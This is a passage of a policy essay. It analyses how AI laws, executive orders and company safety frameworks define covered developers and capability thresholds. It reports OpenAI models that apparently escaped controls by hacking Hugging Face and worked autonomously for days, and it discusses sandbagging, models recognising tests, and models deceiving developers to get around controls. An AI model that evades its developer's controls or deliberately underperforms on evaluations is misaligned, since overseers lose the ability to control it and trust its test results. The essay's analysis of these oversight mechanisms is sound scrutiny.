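where ⊆ means "is contained in". Adding a condition with "and" can remove developers from a class but never bring one in. Adding an alternative with "or" can bring developers in but never remove one. Deleting a condition or an alternative has the opposite effect. An exemption works like an "and", since "except models released before August" means "and released in August or later".

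The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act changed the state laws' wording in several of these ways, as the Future of Privacy Forum shows. Its definition of a critical safety incident no longer required actual harm, so more incidents would have counted. The definition also dropped a model's deception of its developers as a separate ground, which would have excluded some incidents. The draft added a $50 million revenue condition to the definition of a frontier developer, which could only shrink that class.

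The table applies four definitions to five imaginary developers. The carmaker's total revenue includes the rest of its corporate group.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Total revenue | AI revenue | AI research spending | State laws, any frontier developer | State laws, large developer | Federal draft | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
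| Lab with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | None | $2 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carmaker's AI unit | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $100 million | $600 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient lab | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | $900 million | $700 million | No | No | No | Yes |
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | $60 million | $40 million | No | No | No | No |

A threshold of 10^25 operations with no other condition would cover all five.

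### The $500 million floor

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. It requires a company-wide risk framework and assessments of internal use only from a "large frontier developer", defined as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The statute counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as part of the developer's revenue. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A company with high revenue therefore can't avoid the upper tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales, and the carmaker's unit in the table counts as large.

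New York and Illinois also apply their revenue condition only to the upper tier, but the floor matters more there because both states added duties above it. Both require large developers to file ownership and business information, and Illinois also requires them to hire outside auditors. Under the federal draft, a developer below the $50 million floor would have had no frontier duties. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating model development for three years, so the lab with no product would have gone from a few duties under state law to none.

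When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it gave the usual argument for revenue floors, that startups and smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The argument is good when a low compute threshold would otherwise cover many modest firms, but weaker when the threshold is 10^26 operations. A training run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024, and a company that can pay for one can usually afford a compliance officer. At that threshold, the floor mainly exempts developers with plenty of money and few sales.

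Some companies plan to develop advanced AI before they have revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at the start that its first product would be superintelligence. Its training compute is not public, so it may not be a frontier developer under SB 53. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had no revenue, the law would place it in the lower tier however capable the model was.

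Revenue also lags behind capability. The tier depends on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that launched its first product in January and earned $3 billion by December would remain in the lower tier until the new year. The number of exempt developers could grow too, as cheaper computing lets companies with smaller budgets afford 10^26 operations.

OpenAI already qualified for the upper tier when California adopted the revenue floor, because it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its revenue was far above $500 million.

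### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government, proposes a different combination. A "Covered Developer" would have to develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

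If the spending condition were enough on its own, a chip company with a large AI research budget would be covered even if it had never trained a large model. Anthropic avoided this by requiring developers to meet "both" criteria and putting the "or" inside the second one.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the definition Anthropic proposed covers Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, so the class had members from the start.

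The proposal's compute threshold is ten times lower than the state laws', but its class is broader only in some ways. It covers the efficient lab, which the state laws miss entirely. Its spending alternative also covers the lab with no product, which the state laws put in their lower tier. But the proposal leaves out the carmaker's unit, a large developer under SB 53, because it counts only revenue from AI.

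Counting only AI revenue makes some sense, because a carmaker's car sales are a poor measure of its progress in AI, and a company with a small AI business may not be worth a regulator's attention. But the unit in the table has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and its parent could easily pay for testing. The proposed definition also has no rule about affiliates, so a group could try to divide its AI sales and research among several companies to keep the one training the models below both floors.

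The state laws impose some duties on frontier developers below the revenue floor. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer below both floors would have none. The proposal would require more of covered developers, including hiring an independent evaluator and publishing a risk report at least every six months.

PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic plan with lower floors of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The June proposal raised the revenue floor fivefold to $500 million, the figure in the state laws, and dropped capital spending, which would include spending on data centres. It also adjusts the revenue floor for inflation, so rising prices alone would not bring in more companies. The earlier plan dealt only with transparency, and a higher floor is easier to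 justify when companies above it have heavier duties.

Anthropic recommended that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because dangerous models may take less compute to train.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, the same threshold as in June.

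Press coverage leaves unclear whether the draft kept the revenue and spending floors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). A faithful translation would include the floors, but Cimino also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted.

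David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That concern is reasonable if the bill relies on compute alone, since dozens of models had already passed 10^25 operations and the number was growing. But if the June floors apply, the bill would not cover a startup until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research.

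Sacks discussed the threshold again on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations he associated with leading models and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, since a threshold near 10^27 would have missed most of the company's 2026 models.

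The October draft also has a second, much narrower class of models that the government could block. The Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If any of these conditions were not met, a model would be outside this class, however far it exceeded the compute threshold.

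Cimino said the damage and casualty figures came directly from California law. They do come from SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas the draft uses them to decide when a court may stop a model. The higher bar makes some sense because stopping a model is more drastic. Politico reported that none of the AI hacking incidents disclosed that summer appeared to have caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A model could still meet the test, because it concerns imminent risk and a court could act before any harm occurred.

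Critics thought the draft made blocking too hard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order caused. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He argues that with many state laws pre-empted, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

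Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, though the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. Export controls had shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models that summer, after what Politico described as a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with officials. Hashim concludes that the company was protecting its business, but a company in that position would have reason to want judicial checks whether its concern was commercial or constitutional. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption.

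### Models released before a cut-off date

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. If a provider placed a model on the European market before that date, Article 111 gives it until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Models already above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations got two extra years to comply if they were on sale in Europe before 2 August 2025. The duties that took effect immediately on that date therefore covered no model already on the market, only later releases. This resembles an empty class, but it differs from the American threshold of 2023 because the date of the first release was largely up to the developers, who were releasing models every few weeks.

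A delay also has less effect than a permanent exemption. For instance, a provider must document how it trained a model, and it may not have kept the records for a model it built before the law existed. A two-year delay gives it time to reconstruct them, or to withdraw the model without ever complying.

A date condition depends on what counts as a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider later builds on the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore make a model from early 2025 much more capable through extensive reinforcement learning and argue that the 2027 deadline still applied. A provider that began a new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

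In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not change the August 2027 date for older general-purpose models.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release is a convenient trigger because it is public and a prototype may change daily before then. But a duty that begins at release, such as the state laws' transparency report, doesn't apply to a model that only the developer's own staff and software use.

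SB 53 partly fills this gap by making large developers assess the risks of internal use, but developers below the revenue floor are exempt from that duty. The lab with no product has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It needs no transparency report because it has released nothing, and it needs no framework or internal-use assessment because it has earned nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. Together, the release condition and the revenue floor exempt the lab from most of the law, even though it could be working on one of the most powerful models in the world.

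The June framework deals with internal models more directly. A covered developer would have to include in its risk report every model it serves to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. The developer would presumably judge which models are substantially riskier, at least until an outside evaluator reviewed the report. The framework would require a system card, the detailed document on a single model, only for general access, so a model released to a few chosen partners would appear in the risk report but would not need a card.

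Incidents inside a company raise a similar problem. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which California officials placed below SB 53's reporting threshold, might not have met Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident either. That definition includes the theft of a model, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which clearly fits the hack. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An escape that involved no deception would not meet the deception requirement.

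### The classified test of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

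The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If the model would be covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for AI models.

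The developer of a covered model therefore has no legal duty to do anything. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and developers keep control over release dates. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that decline to take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

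WilmerHale expected the criteria for a covered model to be a focus of rulemaking and discussion with interested parties. The White House instead completed the framework by its August deadline and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on White House meetings as saying that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. The closed-source requirement excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An open model with the same hacking ability as a covered one would be outside the framework, even though nobody could recall it after its release.

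The framework also seems to focus on models near release. Axios' sources said officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. A developer might therefore use an internal model to find vulnerabilities for months before the government receives it.

The administration had named no covered model by 12 August 2026, when Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that it had not identified the models likely to qualify. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Smaller laboratories were unhappy because they could not judge whether a future model would be affected.

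There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A serious test of hacking might use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to attackers. Publishing the pass mark would show rival governments what American intelligence considers dangerous. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test, or stop just short of the mark. Campus Technology concedes that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

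These reasons apply to the test questions and the pass mark, but less well to the rest of the framework, which The Next Web reports is not classified. The government could presumably publish the review procedure, the exclusion of open models and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any software flaws.

The harder objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the class is empty. Anyone could estimate how far models fell below the 10^26 threshold, but outsiders can't do this when the threshold is secret. If the public hears of no designation, it may be because no model is good enough at hacking to qualify, because the NSA has designated several without announcing it, or because the NSA hasn't tested any since no developer volunteered one.

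The order's wording suggests that its drafters expected the class to have members soon. Officials had 30 days to help civilian agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including "where appropriate, covered frontier models". That was a month before the deadline for deciding what a covered frontier model was. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one obvious candidate. The Next Web reported the same month that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It would be surprising if a test of advanced cyber capability left that model out, but only people with access to the classified results can check.

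## Capability triggers in the safety frameworks of AI companies

AI companies publish more about their own capability tests than the US government does about its classified one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that describes dangerous capabilities and commits the company to certain protections once a model has them. The company writes the descriptions, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether a model has the capabilities, and it can also rewrite the document. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but leaves most of the content to them, so a disagreement about a company's own wording can now determine whether it broke the law.

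Often, no existing model meets these triggers when a company adopts them. When OpenAI adopted version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, it had concluded that none of its models could pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. Less than seventeen months later, it placed a model in the framework's highest category for cybersecurity.

### From a description to a determination

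OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Both concern severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability makes an existing danger of that size significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a danger with no ready precedent, and the model needs safeguards even during development.

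| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process with laboratory tools and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
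| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Nobody can check most of these descriptions directly, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. It runs automated evaluations on every covered model. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability level, and calls these scores indicative thresholds. For biology, the evaluations include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI can follow the automated evaluations with slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by experts to draw out the capability.

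The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has not reached High capability and recommend nothing further. The group can reach the same conclusion about a model that scores above them, because it has to weigh all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

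Each stage can exclude a model. The description may contain a word that is hard to satisfy, such as "many" in the Critical cyber threshold. The proxy test may require more capability than causing the real harm would, or the testers may stop the model too early. The group may discount a high score. Some models never reach these stages, because a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily needs no extra measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

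Judgement is still useful. A fixed pass mark would be easier for outsiders to check, but a model can reach one by having seen the answers in training. OpenAI worried about this when its Astra model scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, and gave weight to both results.

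Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. In 2025 Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but was still below the Critical Capability Level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. That November it reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached none of the Critical Capability Levels.

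The alert gives Google time to prepare, and outsiders learn from it that a model is close to the threshold for full protections. But Google still decides when a model has reached that threshold.

### What a low score is worth

A model's score depends partly on how long testers let it work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by giving AI agents different budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes one test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

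Around 8% of AISI's narrower hacking tasks also required at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the best recent models could do 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. This matters for frameworks that use task length as a trigger, such as Anthropic's, which has used software tasks of 2 to 8 hours as a warning sign. AISI's figures are for hacking, so they don't transfer exactly, but a difference in budget that large could place the same model at the bottom of that range or well above the top.

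Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that the gains appear strongest where an agent can check its own work, such as in programming, hacking and mathematics. Two of the three areas in OpenAI's framework depend heavily on programming and hacking.

OpenAI's framework addresses part of this problem. Its testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and the best available tools, and the company treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the framework doesn't specify a token budget, and a lower bound is poor evidence that a model falls below a threshold. To rule out a capability, a company needs an upper bound, or at least evidence that scores have stopped rising as the token budget grows.

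The model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If its testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI plans to use a conservative estimate of the model's real ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous Astra. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily fail it on purpose, but its low scores are less reassuring than those of a model that can't tell a test from real use.

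### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model's capabilities determine which level it needs. ASL-2 is the baseline for ordinary models, ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft, and ASL-4 is for models that are more dangerous still. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires ASL-3 for a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In that version, Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 for a model that can substantially help a state's weapons programme.

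The company has changed some of its main promises since 2023.

| Subject | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the next level | 2023: define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | By May 2025: describe a threshold's safeguards "before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold" |
| Early autonomy | 2023: a model with early signs of being able to replicate itself needs ASL-3 protections | From October 2024: when a model can do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks, aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update and begin fuller tests |
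| Time between full tests | 2023: three months, or sooner after a fourfold rise in effective compute | From October 2024: six months, with the same compute condition |
| Missing safeguards | 2023: do not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without adequate protections | February 2026: publish risk reports and safety goals, and delay development only in narrower circumstances |

The change in the first row postponed the deadline by one level. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy left the details of the ASL-4 protections to a "future update". Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by then. Anthropic had broken no commitment under the new wording, since Opus 4 had not reached an ASL-4 threshold and the company had already written down the capabilities that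 would count. Anthropic said it was waiting because nobody can anticipate the right protections for models "far beyond the current frontier". That is a fair point about distant models, but the 2023 promise covered only the next level, because Anthropic did not want to guess about later ones.

The 2–8 hour checkpoint was also a sensible way to rule out a more serious capability, fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which is one of Anthropic's thresholds. A model that can't finish a day's programming task surely can't do that job. But reaching the checkpoint only required Anthropic to "aim" for the stronger security, which was much less than the 2023 trigger had required. Critics saw this as turning a trigger into a reminder. Anthropic replied that the checkpoint was an early warning and that a model at that level did not yet need the higher protections.

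Anthropic provisionally applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold for that level. Under the 2025 wording of the policy, a company that can't show its model is sufficiently far below a threshold must act as if the model had crossed it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company and is probably the most useful sentence in any of the frameworks.

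Greenblatt, a safety researcher, complained that Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to satisfy just before it needed to. The version of the policy that took effect eight days before the release no longer required the company to defend its models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic listed the change in the policy's public change log and states in the policy that protections should be proportional to the risk. The timing doesn't establish why Anthropic made the change, but the change shows that a company can keep a threshold where it is and still weaken the protections required once a model crosses it.

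The 2025 policy had no threshold for hacking, so hacking ability alone could not have triggered ASL-3, however advanced it was. Anthropic listed cyber operations for further study because it was unclear where to set a threshold and because the same skills might help defenders.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's best-known promise from version 3.0. It would no longer commit to unilaterally hold back a model if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance. TIME reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay a model, however dangerous, if its leaders did not believe the company was leading. Critics said that Anthropic had abandoned its central pledge under commercial pressure. Anthropic replied that stopping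 alone while less careful competitors continued would not make anyone safer. This argument has some force, but the same competitors existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

### When the tests run out

The checkpoint could rule out an automated researcher only as long as models failed it. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of its automated tests of AI research. Because high scores no longer distinguished a helpful assistant from a model that could replace a researcher, the company turned to its own staff instead.

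Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who heavily used Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could substitute for an entry-level researcher after three months of work on tools around it.

A survey of 16 employees can't show that nearly all employees agree. If 17% of a company's employees believed that its model could do an entry-level researcher's job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). A survey in which none of the 16 held that view would therefore be compatible with about one in six employees holding it. The respondents also work for the company whose duties depend on their answers, and an entry-level researcher's job is hard to define in a survey question.

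METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objected that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

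A model can make a laboratory much faster without replacing any employees, and a threshold defined by replacement will not capture that speedup. In an Anthropic survey, 18 users of Opus 4.5 reported a median doubling of their productivity, and the mean was more than threefold. The true figures are probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

Outsiders have trouble checking such conclusions because much of the evidence is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey, which the report only summarized. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI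 research at Anthropic had accelerated in October 2026. Such an assessment measures the speed-up directly, without asking employees whether a model could replace a colleague.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, writing in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. In *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex performed much like two earlier models and completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI had rated another earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as very capable but below High, and had predicted that models would cross the threshold soon.

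The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own High rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Those safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or works against them. SB 53 had taken effect in January, so breaking the framework could have led to a fine of millions of dollars.

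OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability was accompanied by long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

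The disagreement between OpenAI and The Midas Project rests largely on one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment when a model that is High in cybersecurity is used internally on a large scale, and it doesn't mention autonomy. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its technical controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI reads this phrase as a condition on the safeguard, since the safeguard exists to deal with that risk. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, so that the protections are required whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.

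Another part of the framework favours the critics. It lists several arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI would not need that argument if models without autonomy were already exempt from the requirement. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to make the argument in a safeguards report, explain how good the evidence was and persuade its Safety Advisory Group. The best support for OpenAI's position is the framework's entry for long-range autonomy, which lists a misalignment report for High models as a "potential response" to that capability. The wording was unclear, but the clearer parts suggest that the safeguards were required.

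OpenAI also treated missing evidence differently in the two judgements. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model met that level. For long-range autonomy, which it had no definitive way of measuring, it concluded from proxy tests and the opinion of its experts that the model had not demonstrated the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, doubt about autonomy would have counted in favour of applying the safeguards.

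The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complied with SB 53 and European rules. The Preparedness Framework continued to cover practices that went beyond the law. Splitting the documents may make the legal duties clearer, but it could also leave some of the company's broader promises outside the text that a state can enforce.

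### The first Critical model

The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a lack of autonomy was no longer an excuse. OpenAI did have some safeguards, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

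A more serious question was whether the two models had already reached Critical, and several people quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, thought they had. The models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they had reached Critical, but that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws used in the hack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and said it was reviewing the incident.

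On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it. Astra had built one chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so neither of the models in the July hack had received that rating.

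OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, although it could have argued otherwise. The threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the examples OpenAI published were one browser and one operating system. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post about the 2025 version, had called the threshold extremely high. OpenAI's decision is evidence against the idea that companies will always use vague wording to avoid an unfavorable rating.

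Astra's Critical rating restricted OpenAI less than the framework's wording might suggest, because the formal duty to halt development began and ended in the same announcement. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the hack and held back its largest run for longer, before it made any formal determination. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and customers got the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

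OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down when it suspected the danger, which was better than waiting for a formal finding. But during the weeks when Astra's rating was undecided, OpenAI chose how much to pause and when to resume, and the framework never forced it to halt a project it wanted to continue.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it still applied the 2025 conditions for the Critical level.

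### Which levels are still empty

Dates of adoption and first use show how long each of OpenAI's classes stayed empty.

| Level | First model OpenAI treated as reaching it | Time after April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 3 months |
| High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 10 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 16 months |
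| High, self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (the first released to the public) | 19 months |
| Critical, biology | None announced | Over 19 months so far |
| Critical, self-improvement | None announced | Over 19 months so far |

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that only Astra is High for self-improvement. In July, no GPT-5.6 model had reached that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached it. He doubted that either GPT-6.2 model was Critical for biology but was not confident.

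The High rating for self-improvement has little formal effect. Astra met the threshold, but the rating's only specific requirement is a set of security controls that the model already needed because of its ratings in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it also strengthened its monitoring, but the rating did not require this under the 2025 framework.

Reaching the Critical level for self-improvement would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach this level by being a superhuman research scientist, but the framework names no test for that. It can also do so by speeding up progress so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (for example, four weeks), "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI would have about three new generations of models before it could confirm that a model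 had met this second condition.

OpenAI would also have to decide what counts as a generation, and the framework gives only one example, the step from o1 to o3.

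## Superintelligence bans and pacing limits that start above today's models

Company frameworks tie their highest levels to particular dangers, such as hacking or weapons. Other proposals would restrict AI according to how far its general ability exceeds that of people. Some would ban superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans, and others would make developers stop at a series of limits before reaching it. Most of these proposals are not meant to restrict today's models.

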